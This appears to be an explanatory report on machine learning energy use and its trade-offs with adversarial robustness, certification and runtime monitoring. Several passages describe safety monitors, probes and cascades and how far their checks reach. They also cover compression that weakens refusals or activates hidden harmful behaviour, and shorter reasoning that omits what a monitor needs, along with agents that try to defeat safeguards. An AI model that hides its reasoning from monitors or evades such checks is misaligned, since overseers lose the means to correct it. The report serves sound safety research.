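# Energy efficiency in machine learning and its trade-off with robustness and certification

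## What energy efficiency, robustness and certification mean

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer has adjusted step by step to fit examples. The model's energy efficiency is how much useful work it does per unit of electricity. Its robustness is how well it keeps working correctly when something disturbs its inputs, either by chance (fog on a camera lens, a misspelt word) or on purpose. Certification can mean either a mathematical proof about a model's behaviour on a given input or an authority's approval of a finished product.

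Robustness training, testing, proofs and monitoring are all used to justify trust in a model, and are together called assurance. They all require computation, which uses electricity. Whether assurance conflicts with saving energy therefore depends partly on the amounts of energy involved, starting with how much the model uses without assurance.

### From operations to watt-hours

Developers train a model once, and then computers run it for every request, which is called inference. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, generate text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Inference takes up to 90% of their life-cycle energy, according to *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026). *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2024) cites lower shares: 60% for Google's machine learning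 in 2019–2021 and 70% of power capacity at Meta. The share also depends on whether training includes the many experiments and abandoned models that precede the final training run. That run makes up less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI.

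A rough energy estimate starts by counting operations, that is, single additions and multiplications. To process or generate one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training does the same and then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, so training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of training text. For a model with N parameters:

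$$\text{training operations} \approx 6 \times N \times \text{training tokens}$$

$$\text{inference operations} \approx 2 \times N \times \text{tokens processed or generated}$$

$$\text{energy in joules} \approx \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{operations per joule}} \times \text{PUE}$$

A watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total power divided by the power its computers draw, and it accounts for cooling and power conversion. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, lists PUE values between 1.09 and 1.14 for Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

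Take DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but, by DeepSeek's specification, activates only 49 billion of them for any one token, and N is the active number. Suppose a user sends 500 tokens and gets 500 back. That takes 2 × 49 billion × 1,000, or about 98 trillion operations, close to the 100 trillion that Ostrovsky gives for a typical reply. On the hardware side, NVIDIA rates its current Rubin chip at 17.5 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and fits 40,000 of them into a 100-megawatt site. That comes to 2,500 watts per chip and 7 trillion operations per joule. The reply should then take 14 joules, or 0.004 Wh. (The 100 megawatts appear to cover the whole site, so multiplying by PUE again would count the cooling twice.)

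This estimate is far too low. A real chatbot reply takes around 0.3 Wh, about 75 times more. Part of the gap comes from older chips and different models, but much of it comes from dividing by a peak speed that chips seldom reach. Yang and colleagues checked the same shortcut against measurements of 1,200 image classifiers and found that its estimates were too low by a factor of three on average and almost 40 at worst.

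*Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) explains why memory is a particular problem for language models. The chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each new token, and it spends most of its time waiting for them. A Rubin chip's memory delivers 19.2 trillion bytes per second. Even if every weight took only 4 bits, fetching 49 billion of them would take 1.3 milliseconds, which at 2,500 watts is about 3 joules per token, more than 200 times the energy used for the arithmetic. Spreading the weights over several chips, which a model this size requires, shortens the fetch but multiplies the power, so the total energy stays the same. A user with the machine to themselves would use about 0.44 Wh for the 500-token answer.

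Servers avoid this by generating tokens for many users at once, so that one fetch serves all of them. A server's load can affect its energy use per token as much as the choice of model does. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that energy per token on a server with two NVIDIA chips fell from 2.96 to 0.92 joules as traffic rose from 1 to 16 requests per second.

### How much energy one request takes

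Two figures from 2025 for the energy a chatbot uses per query are still widely quoted. In a June post, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2025). In August, Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google DeepMind, announced 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini text prompt. Newer estimates are similar. A 2026 Microsoft study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, reports a median of 0.31 Wh, with the middle half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh for a short message to a free chatbot is higher, but it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

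Inference dominates because, at 0.34 Wh per answer, a widely used model soon uses more energy answering queries than it took to train. A training run of 10^26 operations, about what Ostrovsky gives for a leading model, would use about 4 gigawatt-hours on Rubin chips at peak speed. ChatGPT was handling a billion messages a day in December 2024, and at that rate it would use as much energy in twelve days, or in five weeks if training actually uses three times the peak-speed estimate.

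Longer work costs much more. These are Bahi's reference values, each the median of the estimates that Bahi judged comparable:

| Request | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| One task delegated to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |
| One coding-agent session | 321 | 41–1,200 |
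| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |

An agent, in this table, is a language model that plans, runs commands, reads the results and continues on its own. The agent rows rest on very little evidence. The 150 Wh comes from one person's logs. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather examined eight weeks of use, in which 1,138 typed prompts set off more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of those tokens were context that the model was re-reading. No company publishes how much energy re-reading takes, so Hausfather tried values from 1% to 25% of the energy needed for new text, and that assumption accounts for most of the range. The 321 Wh for a session is the midpoint between Hausfather's 600 Wh and the 41 Wh from Couch's *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), which applied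 a similar method to much lighter sessions.

Luo and colleagues measured an agent's energy use directly by giving 50 software-repair tasks to a model with 27 billion parameters. Each task took 2,989 kilojoules (830 Wh) on average, more than five times Hausfather's figure, even though the model is small by current standards. However, the agent had the server to itself, and the machine idled while the agent's commands ran. Per token of output, it used 63 times as much energy as the same server did under heavy chat traffic. Although 830 Wh is a good measurement for an unshared machine, it is therefore a poor guide to the energy use of a commercial service.

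Modelled figures can also be too high. *Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, 2026) estimates that a ten-turn conversation uses 10.5 to 169.5 Wh, depending on the model, but it assumes chips from 2022 and 16-bit weights throughout. The Microsoft study found that assumptions that didn't match real services had inflated prominent public estimates by a factor of 4 to 20.

An energy estimate also depends on which parts of the machine it includes. Google's 0.24 Wh covers the chips, the rest of the server, idle spare machines and cooling; when Google counts only the active chips, it gets 0.10 Wh. On Luo and colleagues' server, the graphics chips' own meters did not record 41–45% of the energy. The specifications of larger machines also show a gap. The eight chips in an NVIDIA DGX B200 server draw 1,000 watts each, or 8,000 in total, according to Lockwood's notes, while NVIDIA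 (2026) puts the whole server's maximum at about 14,300 watts.

### Ways of saving energy

Running servers closer to full capacity and using newer chips both save energy while leaving the model essentially unchanged. Most other methods change the model, its working memory or the text it generates.

Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, which reduces the data fetched from memory and makes arithmetic faster and more energy-efficient. A Rubin chip performs 4 quadrillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 17.5 quadrillion on 8-bit ones, or 1.6 and 7 trillion operations per joule. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a figure of up to 1.4 trillion at 16 bits for the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2022. The H100 figure covers the chip alone, while the Rubin figure covers a whole site, so the 16-bit gain is larger than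 the difference between them. Still, much of the recent progress in hardware benefits only models that tolerate fewer bits. DeepSeek V4 Pro already ships with most of its weights in 4 bits.

Pruning deletes weights, or whole blocks of them, that contribute little to the output. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model is then used in its place.

Compressing the key-value cache saves working memory. While a language model processes text, the server stores intermediate results for every token (the "keys" and "values") so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This cache grows with each token, and the chip has to read it back for every new one. Designers shrink it by letting several parts of the model share entries, by storing each entry as a shorter list of numbers, or by merging neighbouring entries. DeepSeek V4 merges every four entries into one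 in some of its layers, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. The cache matters most for agents, whose typical prompts now run to 68,000 tokens. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues calculate that an agent's request takes 13 times the energy of an ordinary one. Reusing work on text that the server has already processed reduces this to 4.8 times, and the cache accounts for 86% of the remaining energy.

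Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and shortening it reduces energy use almost proportionally. In Luo and colleagues' tests, turning reasoning on added 75% more tokens on competition mathematics and 21% on easier problems, while energy per token stayed within 1%. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues instead derive that energy use grows faster than length, because each token enlarges the cache for all later tokens. The two results probably differ because Luo's answers, at about 10,000 tokens for the harder problems, were too short for the cache to matter much compared with the model's weights. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues also found that accuracy per joule peaks at a moderate amount of reasoning.

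Running a chip at a lower voltage saves energy because the energy used to switch a circuit is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage. Cutting the voltage by 10% saves about 19% of that energy. But if the voltage falls below the manufacturer's safety margin, some bits will be incorrect.

These savings multiply when combined. An earlier version of the Microsoft study, *Energy Use of AI Inference*, estimates that single improvements to models, serving software or hardware cut energy per query by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5, and that combining them could plausibly cut it by a factor of 8 to 20.

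### The kinds of assurance

Much of the research on robustness concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. For example, changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to see can make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer makes new adversarial examples against the model throughout training and trains it to answer them correctly. Testers then attack the finished model and count the failures. A good result means that those attacks failed, but a stronger attack might still succeed.

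A certificate closes that gap for a limited set of cases. It is a mathematical guarantee that no disturbance within a stated size changes the model's answer on a given input. If f is the model, x the input and ε the permitted size, the certificate asserts

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where the double bars measure the distance between two inputs, for instance the largest change to any pixel. With ε at 1% of full brightness, the guarantee covers every image that anyone could make by brightening or darkening the pixels of that photograph by up to 1%, including those that no tester thought of. It does not cover a sticker on the sign, or the next photograph. Nor does it make the answer right: a model that takes the stop sign for a speed limit can have a perfectly valid certificate for doing so.

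Product certification is a separate activity in which an authority or assessor approves a product against a standard, as aviation authorities do for aircraft parts. The assessor examines the product's design, the process that produced it, the test records and the intended use. The evidence may include a mathematical certificate, but many certified products have none, and having certificates for a thousand images does not mean a model is approved for use in aircraft.

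Testing and both kinds of certification mostly happen before a model is deployed. After deployment, a monitor can check the model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activity while it runs. Some monitors are language models that check every reply. A probe is a much smaller monitor, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input while the model generates text. Operators can also chain monitors into a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute checks everything and passes only doubtful cases to one that needs more.

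### Overhead, and where the two subjects meet

The overhead of an assurance measure is the extra computation or energy it uses, as a share of what the model uses without it. This percentage means little unless the baseline is stated. A hypothetical monitor that uses 0.03 Wh per Gemini prompt would have an overhead of 12.5% against Google's full figure of 0.24 Wh, but 30% against the chips-only figure of 0.10 Wh. If engineers then halved the model's energy use, both percentages would double, even though the monitor had not changed.

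Energy efficiency and assurance interact in three ways. The most obvious is that assurance uses energy, because adversarial training makes training longer, proofs take computing time, and a monitor adds computation to every request.

Quantizing or pruning a model to save energy changes its weights, so the original's test results and certificates don't automatically apply to the new copy. The copy may behave almost identically, or a quantized chatbot may refuse fewer harmful requests than the original. Someone has to check the copy again or prove that the change was too small to matter.

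Finally, both compete for the same chips, electricity and engineers' time. Bahi describes electricity supply as the factor that now limits how fast companies can deploy AI. A company short of power has to choose between serving more customers and checking more of what it serves. Saving energy on the model can also help assurance, because the company could use that energy for checking.

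## Four views of whether efficiency and assurance conflict

People who study whether efficiency and assurance conflict give four answers. Some hold that assurance takes energy, so a tight limit on energy means less assurance. Others worry that saving energy damages assurance a developer already has. Engineers who build monitors tend to say that a well-designed system can provide both efficiency and assurance. Some economists and policy researchers think energy matters little, because competition and company priorities determine how much checking a developer does. The four groups mostly write about different technologies and seldom respond to one another, and their arguments are more compatible than their conclusions suggest.

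### Assurance costs energy

Stronger assurance usually takes more computation. Training against stronger attacks takes more steps, and a larger monitor performs more operations on every token. If the energy budget is fixed, a developer who wants more assurance has to give up something else, or accept less assurance if there is nothing else to give up.

Hasan, Shahid and Imteaj (2024) argue in *Towards Sustainable SecureML* that defences against adversarial examples add computation throughout a model's life, and that more robust models therefore cause higher carbon emissions. Attackers could make this worse by designing attacks that force the defender to compute more. To measure the trade-off, they divide the relative change in emissions by the relative change in robustness. A defence that raised emissions by 30% and accuracy under attack by 60% would score 0.5. They label scores above 1 "Eco-Costly"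 and scores below 1 "Eco-Efficient". A score of 0 would mean greater robustness with no extra emissions, which they consider desirable but often impractical. An Eco-Efficient defence can still use extra energy, as long as emissions rise proportionally less than robustness.

Companies that train the largest models report a similar overhead. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes how it extended monitoring across its internal training and testing, and says "these safeguards require meaningful compute", roughly a fifth of the compute they monitor.

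Some safeguards add no computation but require a developer to forgo an energy saving. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, mention avoiding "neuralese", which is reasoning that a model carries out in internal numbers instead of readable words. If neuralese needed less energy to reach the same answers, a developer who kept to readable text would forgo that saving, and measurements of the monitor's own overhead would not include it.

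Assurance clearly uses some energy, but the conflict matters only if it uses enough to make developers do noticeably less of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provides some evidence that it does. The paper reports that a 23% overhead made an earlier set of monitors less practical to deploy. But it also gives the rate at which those monitors refused users' requests as a reason, so energy was not the only obstacle.

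### Savings undo assurance already obtained

If a developer quantizes a tested model and nobody tests the copy, the developer may lose assurance without knowing it. This argument would hold even if obtaining assurance required no resources.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, argues that checking the quality of a quantized model's answers is no substitute for testing its safety. Developers often check quality first and test safety "only later, if at all", which relies on any damage from compression showing up as worse answers. Kadadekar argues that quality could stand in for safety only if the two moved together in every family of models, and that an average correlation can hide families in which they move in opposite directions. A quality test catches a compressed model that gets worse at everything, so the main danger is one that writes as well as the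 original but refuses far fewer harmful requests. Kadadekar counts nine of these among 45 compressed versions of small language models. Someone could also produce such a model on purpose. Kadadekar cites work by Egashira and colleagues in which quantization activates harmful behaviour that the full-precision model suppresses.

The weakest premise is that nobody tests the compressed copy. Kadadekar experimented on models and did not study developers' habits, so this premise rests on a description of common practice. A developer who repeated the safety tests would find most of the damage those tests can detect. The argument would then be partly about resources again, because every compressed version needs its own round of testing.

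A related worry is that saving energy could weaken ongoing checks on a model. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought for signs of unwanted behaviour. They depend on its monitorability, meaning how well they can tell from it what influenced the model. To save energy, developers reward models for reasoning in fewer tokens, but a model trained this way has to leave something out, which may be the sentence that would have alerted the monitor. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trace this concern to Korbak and colleagues, Guan and colleagues, and Kaufmann and colleagues. In the extreme case, a model would write down none of its reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that developers have practical reasons to move in that direction, because short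 outputs cost less to serve and benchmarks commonly measure how well models do without a chain of thought.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues themselves are less worried. They note that a complex medical diagnosis may take thousands of tokens to explain, while one sentence is enough to disclose that the user's suggestion influenced the model's answer. If monitors mostly need that one sentence, the rest can be shortened a lot. In their experiments, the shorter reasoning mostly remained monitorable, although it was usually a poorer guide to how the model would answer related questions.

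### Good design gives both

Running a large monitor on every request wastes compute, because most requests are harmless and many are easy to recognise as such. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, argue that monitoring should use more compute only when an input is hard to assess or when more compute is available. Cunningham and colleagues add that a probe needs almost no extra compute, because it reuses computation the model has already done.

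The saving from a two-stage cascade is easy to work out. Let c₁ be the cost of the cheap monitor, c₂ the cost of the expensive one, and p the share of requests that the cheap monitor passes on. Then

$$\text{average cost per request} = c_1 + p \times c_2$$

If the first monitor uses a third as much compute as the second and passes on a tenth of requests, roughly as in one of the systems built by Cunningham and colleagues, the total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the compute needed to run the second monitor on every request. If the first monitor is a probe, its compute, c₁, is close to zero and the total falls towards 10%. The first monitor can also raise many false alarms without annoying users, because flagged requests go to the second monitor instead of being refused immediately.

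Oldfield and colleagues apply the same idea inside a single classifier. It starts as a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. Further terms account for combinations of two, three or more internal units, and the classifier computes them only while the result is still uncertain. An operator can instead set the number of terms in advance for every request. Oldfield and colleagues call this a "safety dial" that developers and regulators can use to get stronger protection, so even here more protection can mean more computation.

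A cascade catches only what its first monitor passes on, and better hardware can't change that. If the first monitor flags 90% of harmful requests and the second confirms 95% of those, the system catches about 86%. Designers can make the first monitor more sensitive, but then p rises and the cascade uses more compute. The overhead depends on the task too. OpenAI's new monitoring is also a cascade that begins with classifiers reading internal activity, and its overhead is still about a fifth. Its later stages examine an agent's whole sequence of actions for problems such as data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, which is probably harder than recognising a request for help with a chemical weapon.

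Monitoring is also a favourable case for this argument because easy requests can be given less scrutiny. Adversarial training and certification happen before deployment, when there are no such requests to sort, so any savings there have to come from other ideas. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes the monitorability of reasoning a training objective, so that a developer doesn't have to hope that it persists.

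### Energy is not what limits assurance

Electricity is a small part of the cost of computation. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt American AI data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year. Based on the model's inputs (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71% utilization and a PUE of 1.14), electricity accounts for about $0.59 billion of that, or 7%. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore make computation about 7% more expensive. If the servers and networking equipment lasted only three years, the total would rise to around $13 billion. On these numbers, the cost of a monitor depends much more on the chips it occupies than on the power it draws.

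The companies also choose how to use their chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a developer dividing its compute among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. A chip assigned to safety is unavailable for the other two uses, which bring in revenue or keep the company ahead of its rivals.

Economic models of AI races explain why safety could receive only a small share of what efficiency saves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two of them. Armstrong and colleagues (2016) model how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) show that greater industry fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop,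 and finds that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progresses almost as fast as the firms can develop. If these models are right, a company that saves energy will probably use it to compete and may do no more checking than before.

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reports the same argument from critics of the industry. One of them is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals. Kokotajlo thinks the leading companies should stop putting their computing power into improving models. Mills also cites people who expect the threat of civil or criminal liability to make companies careful. They disagree with Kokotajlo about the outcome, but they also expect incentives to decide it.

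Several proposals would directly set the share of resources that goes to safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests the government require developers to spend, for example, at least 25% of their compute on safety research whose results they publish, and at least 70% on outside customers. Larsen and Dean, writing for the same group, want companies to disclose how they use their compute, with independent auditors checking the figures, and to move some of it away from capabilities research. Gan mentions two earlier examples: OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the compute it had secured by then, and a call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Most of these resources would go to research into safety methods rather than to checking a particular model before and during use, though AI Futures Project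 lists better monitoring among the uses of safety compute.

The main objection is that electricity can be scarce even where it is cheap. In a report, Anthropic expects the American AI sector to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and calls meeting AI's power needs "a significant challenge". Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people commonly think. If Anthropic is right, the 7% figure understates what energy is worth, because a company without enough power can't run chips it has already paid for. The real cost of running a monitor would then include the revenue the same electricity could have earned. The company would still choose how to divide the power it had.

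### Where the views are compatible

The four arguments are largely about different quantities. Suppose a developer has an energy or compute budget B and devotes a share s of it to assurance. Let c be the cost of one unit of assurance, and v the fraction of that assurance that still applies to the model in use. Then

$$\text{assurance in force} \approx v \times \frac{s \times B}{c}$$

Assurance doesn't really come in units, but the formula helps separate the claims, which could all be true at once. People who stress the resources assurance requires say that B is limited and c is high. Kadadekar warns about v. Cunningham and colleagues show ways to reduce c, and the race models concern s.

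It also shows why saving energy can increase assurance, reduce it or leave it unchanged. If quantization lets a developer do 50% more with the same budget, but only 60% of the earlier assurance still applies to the quantized model, assurance falls to 1.5 × 0.6, or 90% of its previous level. Repeating the tests could restore v and turn the loss into a gain. More efficient monitors may not increase assurance if the developer spends less on them. If c halves and the developer responds by halving s, assurance stays the same.

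Rules that change s can also change which technology a company prefers. The AI Futures Project argues that under an enforced limit on risk, companies would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if these were ten times less efficient. The limit would not reduce the extra energy these algorithms use, but without it, a company that adopted them alone would fall behind.

### The questions that divide them

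The remaining disagreements are mostly about facts, and the answers may differ from one kind of assurance to another.

1. **How much energy does robustness cost in training and in use?** A large and unavoidable cost would support Hasan and colleagues. If it is mostly a one-off cost of training, it matters much less for a model that answers billions of requests.
2. **How does the cost of a certificate grow with the model?** If it grows much faster than the cost of running the model, no realistic energy budget will buy certificates for the largest models.
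3. **Do compressed language models keep their safety behaviour?** Kadadekar's argument is strongest if the losses are common, large and invisible to quality tests. It is weaker if some methods of compression reliably avoid them.
4. **Does a certificate still hold on low-power hardware?** A proof may assume exact arithmetic, while real chips round their results and can make errors at low voltage.
5. **How cheaply can an operator monitor a running model?** The case for good design depends on whether cheap first checks still work when attackers adapt to them.
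6. **Is shorter reasoning harder to monitor?** If monitors need only a small part of the text, developers can save most of the energy and keep the check.
7. **Do cost pressure and the law change what developers do?** If developers skip affordable checks, cheaper ones won't be enough. If they adopt checks once the price falls, engineering can do much of the work that others expect from regulation.

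## How much energy robustness costs in training and in use

Adversarial training uses extra energy during training, but the finished model uses no more per request than an ordinary model of the same size. Making the model larger, or letting it reason longer before it answers, increases the energy used for every request. Most of the published evidence concerns small image classifiers and gives computing time or the number of operations rather than energy.

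### How adversarial training works

In ordinary training, a developer adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the model's answer is far from the correct label. In adversarial training, the developer reduces the loss on the worst version of each input that an attacker could make within a set limit. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write this as

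$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, x_i is a training image, y_i its label, ℓ the loss, δ the alteration, and ε the most that the alteration may change any pixel. The attacker wants the maximum inside the formula and the developer wants the minimum outside it. Nobody can find the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). For each batch of images, training goes as follows:

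1. Start from no alteration, or a small random one.
2. Run the altered images forwards through the model, compute the loss, and work backwards to find how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.
3. Move every pixel a small distance in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any pixel that has moved further than ε.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 K times in total.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

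The developer has to repeat all of this for every batch, because alterations that caused errors earlier may no longer do so once the model's weights have changed.

Step 2 takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, since both run the model forwards and then backwards. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) therefore estimates that training with K attack steps per weight update takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

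The true factor is somewhat lower. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, point out that an attack step needs gradients only for the image and not for the weights, which halves the cost of its backward pass. An ordinary training step takes as much computation as three forward passes, and an attack step only two. The cost relative to ordinary training is then

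$$\frac{2K + 3}{3}$$

or 7.7 times for the usual ten steps. Bartoldson and colleagues' own training costs 9 times as much as ordinary training (27 forward passes instead of 3), because their loss function also compares the model's answers on the altered and original images.

Measured training times fall between the two formulas' estimates. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, usually with ε set to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. In Shafahi and colleagues' comparison, seven-step training took 5,418 minutes and ordinary training took 780, a factor of 6.9. The K + 1 formula gives a factor of 8, and the finer count gives 5.7.

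### Cheaper versions and how they fail

Shafahi and colleagues' "free" training removes the separate attack steps by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the pixels. It trains on each batch several times in a row so that the alteration can become effective, and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the dataset. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training. The model classified 46.8% of attacked images correctly, against 45.8% after seven-step training. The method saved energy but still reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 86%, compared with 87% for seven-step training and 95% for ordinary training.

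Researchers still use free training. It produced the robust models in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), and Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off and Training Efficiency*, combine it with a method for learning from unlabelled images that needs fewer passes through the data.

Wong and colleagues reduced the attack to one step. Their starting point was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel the full distance at once. Other researchers had dismissed it because models trained on it failed against PGD, but Wong and colleagues found that it worked if each alteration began at a random point. They also borrowed techniques that speed up any training, such as lower-precision arithmetic. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10:

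| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven steps, original setup | 87.3% | 45.8% | 4,966 |
| Seven steps, with speed-ups | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |
| Free, with speed-ups | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| One step of 8/255, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |

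Using a simpler attack accounts for only part of the drop in training time from 4,966 minutes to 12. The original setup used a different network and was tested against a weaker attack, and much of the time saved came from speed-ups that help ordinary training just as much. With the same speed-ups, training with a seven-step attack took almost six times as long as training with a one-step attack and gave 4.6 percentage points more accuracy under attack.

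The two models at 0.0% had what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. A single large step is a good attack only if the loss rises in a roughly straight line from the original image to the altered one. During training, the model can change so that the large step no longer causes mistakes but several small steps still do. The model then looks robust during training. Accuracy on unaltered images doesn't reveal the problem, since one of the collapsed models has 86.1%, more than its working counterpart.

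A random start doesn't reliably prevent this collapse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) explains that it helps by making the average alteration shorter, which keeps the straight-line assumption closer to the truth, and that it fails when ε is larger. In one of that paper's comparisons, single-step training ended with 0.00% accuracy under attack and ten-step training with 50.48%. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start only delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. Researchers have since proposed many remedies, but according to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), these do not adequately explain why the collapse happens. Anyone who uses single-step training to save energy should therefore test the model against a stronger attack throughout training, which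 uses some of the energy saved.

### The Robustness-Carbon Trade-off Index

Hasan and colleagues call their ratio of extra emissions to extra robustness the Robustness-Carbon Trade-off Index (RCTI). With C for a model's carbon emissions and P for its accuracy under attack, it is

$$\text{RCTI} = \left| \frac{(C_{\text{robust}} - C_{\text{base}}) / C_{\text{base}}}{(P_{\text{robust}} - P_{\text{base}}) / P_{\text{base}}} \right|$$

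where "base" is the undefended model. In one of their cases, the attack is FGSM with a strength of 0.2, meaning that it can change each pixel by up to 20% of the brightness range. The undefended model classifies 30.31% of the attacked images correctly and the robust model 91.74%, a relative gain of 203%. Emissions rise from 0.000157 to 0.000222 grams, or 41%. The index is 0.41 / 2.03, or 0.20, which Hasan and colleagues label "Eco-Efficient".

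But the index depends heavily on how badly the undefended model does. The extra emissions stay between 41% and 47% for attack strengths from 0.1 to 0.5, but the index falls from 3.16 at a strength of 0.1 to 0.005 at 0.4. This is because the undefended model's accuracy falls from 84% to 0.5%, and almost any improvement on 0.5% is enormous in relative terms. The robust model classifies only 40% of images correctly at 0.4, compared with 92% at 0.2, yet its index is 37 times better at 0.4.

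The formula fails when the undefended model's accuracy is zero. This happens under a PGD attack of strength 0.4, where the robust model has 2% accuracy. The relative gain is infinite, so the index should approach zero, the best possible score. The paper instead reports an infinite index and the worst label, "Eco-Critical".

The recorded energy may also not be for training at all. The experiment used a small classifier of handwritten digits on a CPU, and the undefended model's time rises from 26 seconds at attack strength 0.1 to 42, 58, 75 and 92 seconds at the higher strengths. An undefended model should not take longer to train when a later attack is stronger, and an FGSM attack takes the same computation at any strength. The steady increases of 16 or 17 seconds look more like a running total of the time spent making and testing attacks. If so, the 41% figure is little evidence of how much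 energy adversarial training uses.

A follow-up, *Evaluating Sustainability and Social Costs of Adversarial Training in Machine Learning* (2024), is more informative because it separates training from use. Ordinary training of a digit classifier took 5.5 Wh, and adversarial training took about 18 Wh at every strength tested. Under the same attack, the best robust model classified 90% of the digits correctly and the undefended one 28%, with nearly identical energy use. The extra 12 Wh of training energy, about as much as 36 short chatbot answers use, therefore raised accuracy under attack by 62 percentage points and added almost nothing to the energy of later use. The index obscures this result because it divides by the change in ordinary accuracy, which is close to zero, so its values in the training rows range from about −3,700 to +10,800.

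### How much robustness extra computation buys

Lee and Chandrakasan (2021) raised this question in *Understanding the Energy vs. Adversarial Robustness Trade-Off in Deep Neural Networks*, published in a journal for circuit designers. Later researchers mostly varied the amount of training computation and measured how this affected robustness.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different sizes, loss functions, attack steps and amounts of data. They sampled the graphics chips' power draw during training and multiplied it by training time and a PUE of 1.58. They then took the most robust model at each level of computation and fitted a curve:

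$$\text{accuracy under attack} \propto \text{operations}^{0.01} \qquad \text{emissions} \propto \text{operations}^{0.95}$$

By this curve, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, an increase of about 2%, for instance from 60% to 61.4%. Emissions rise about ninefold.

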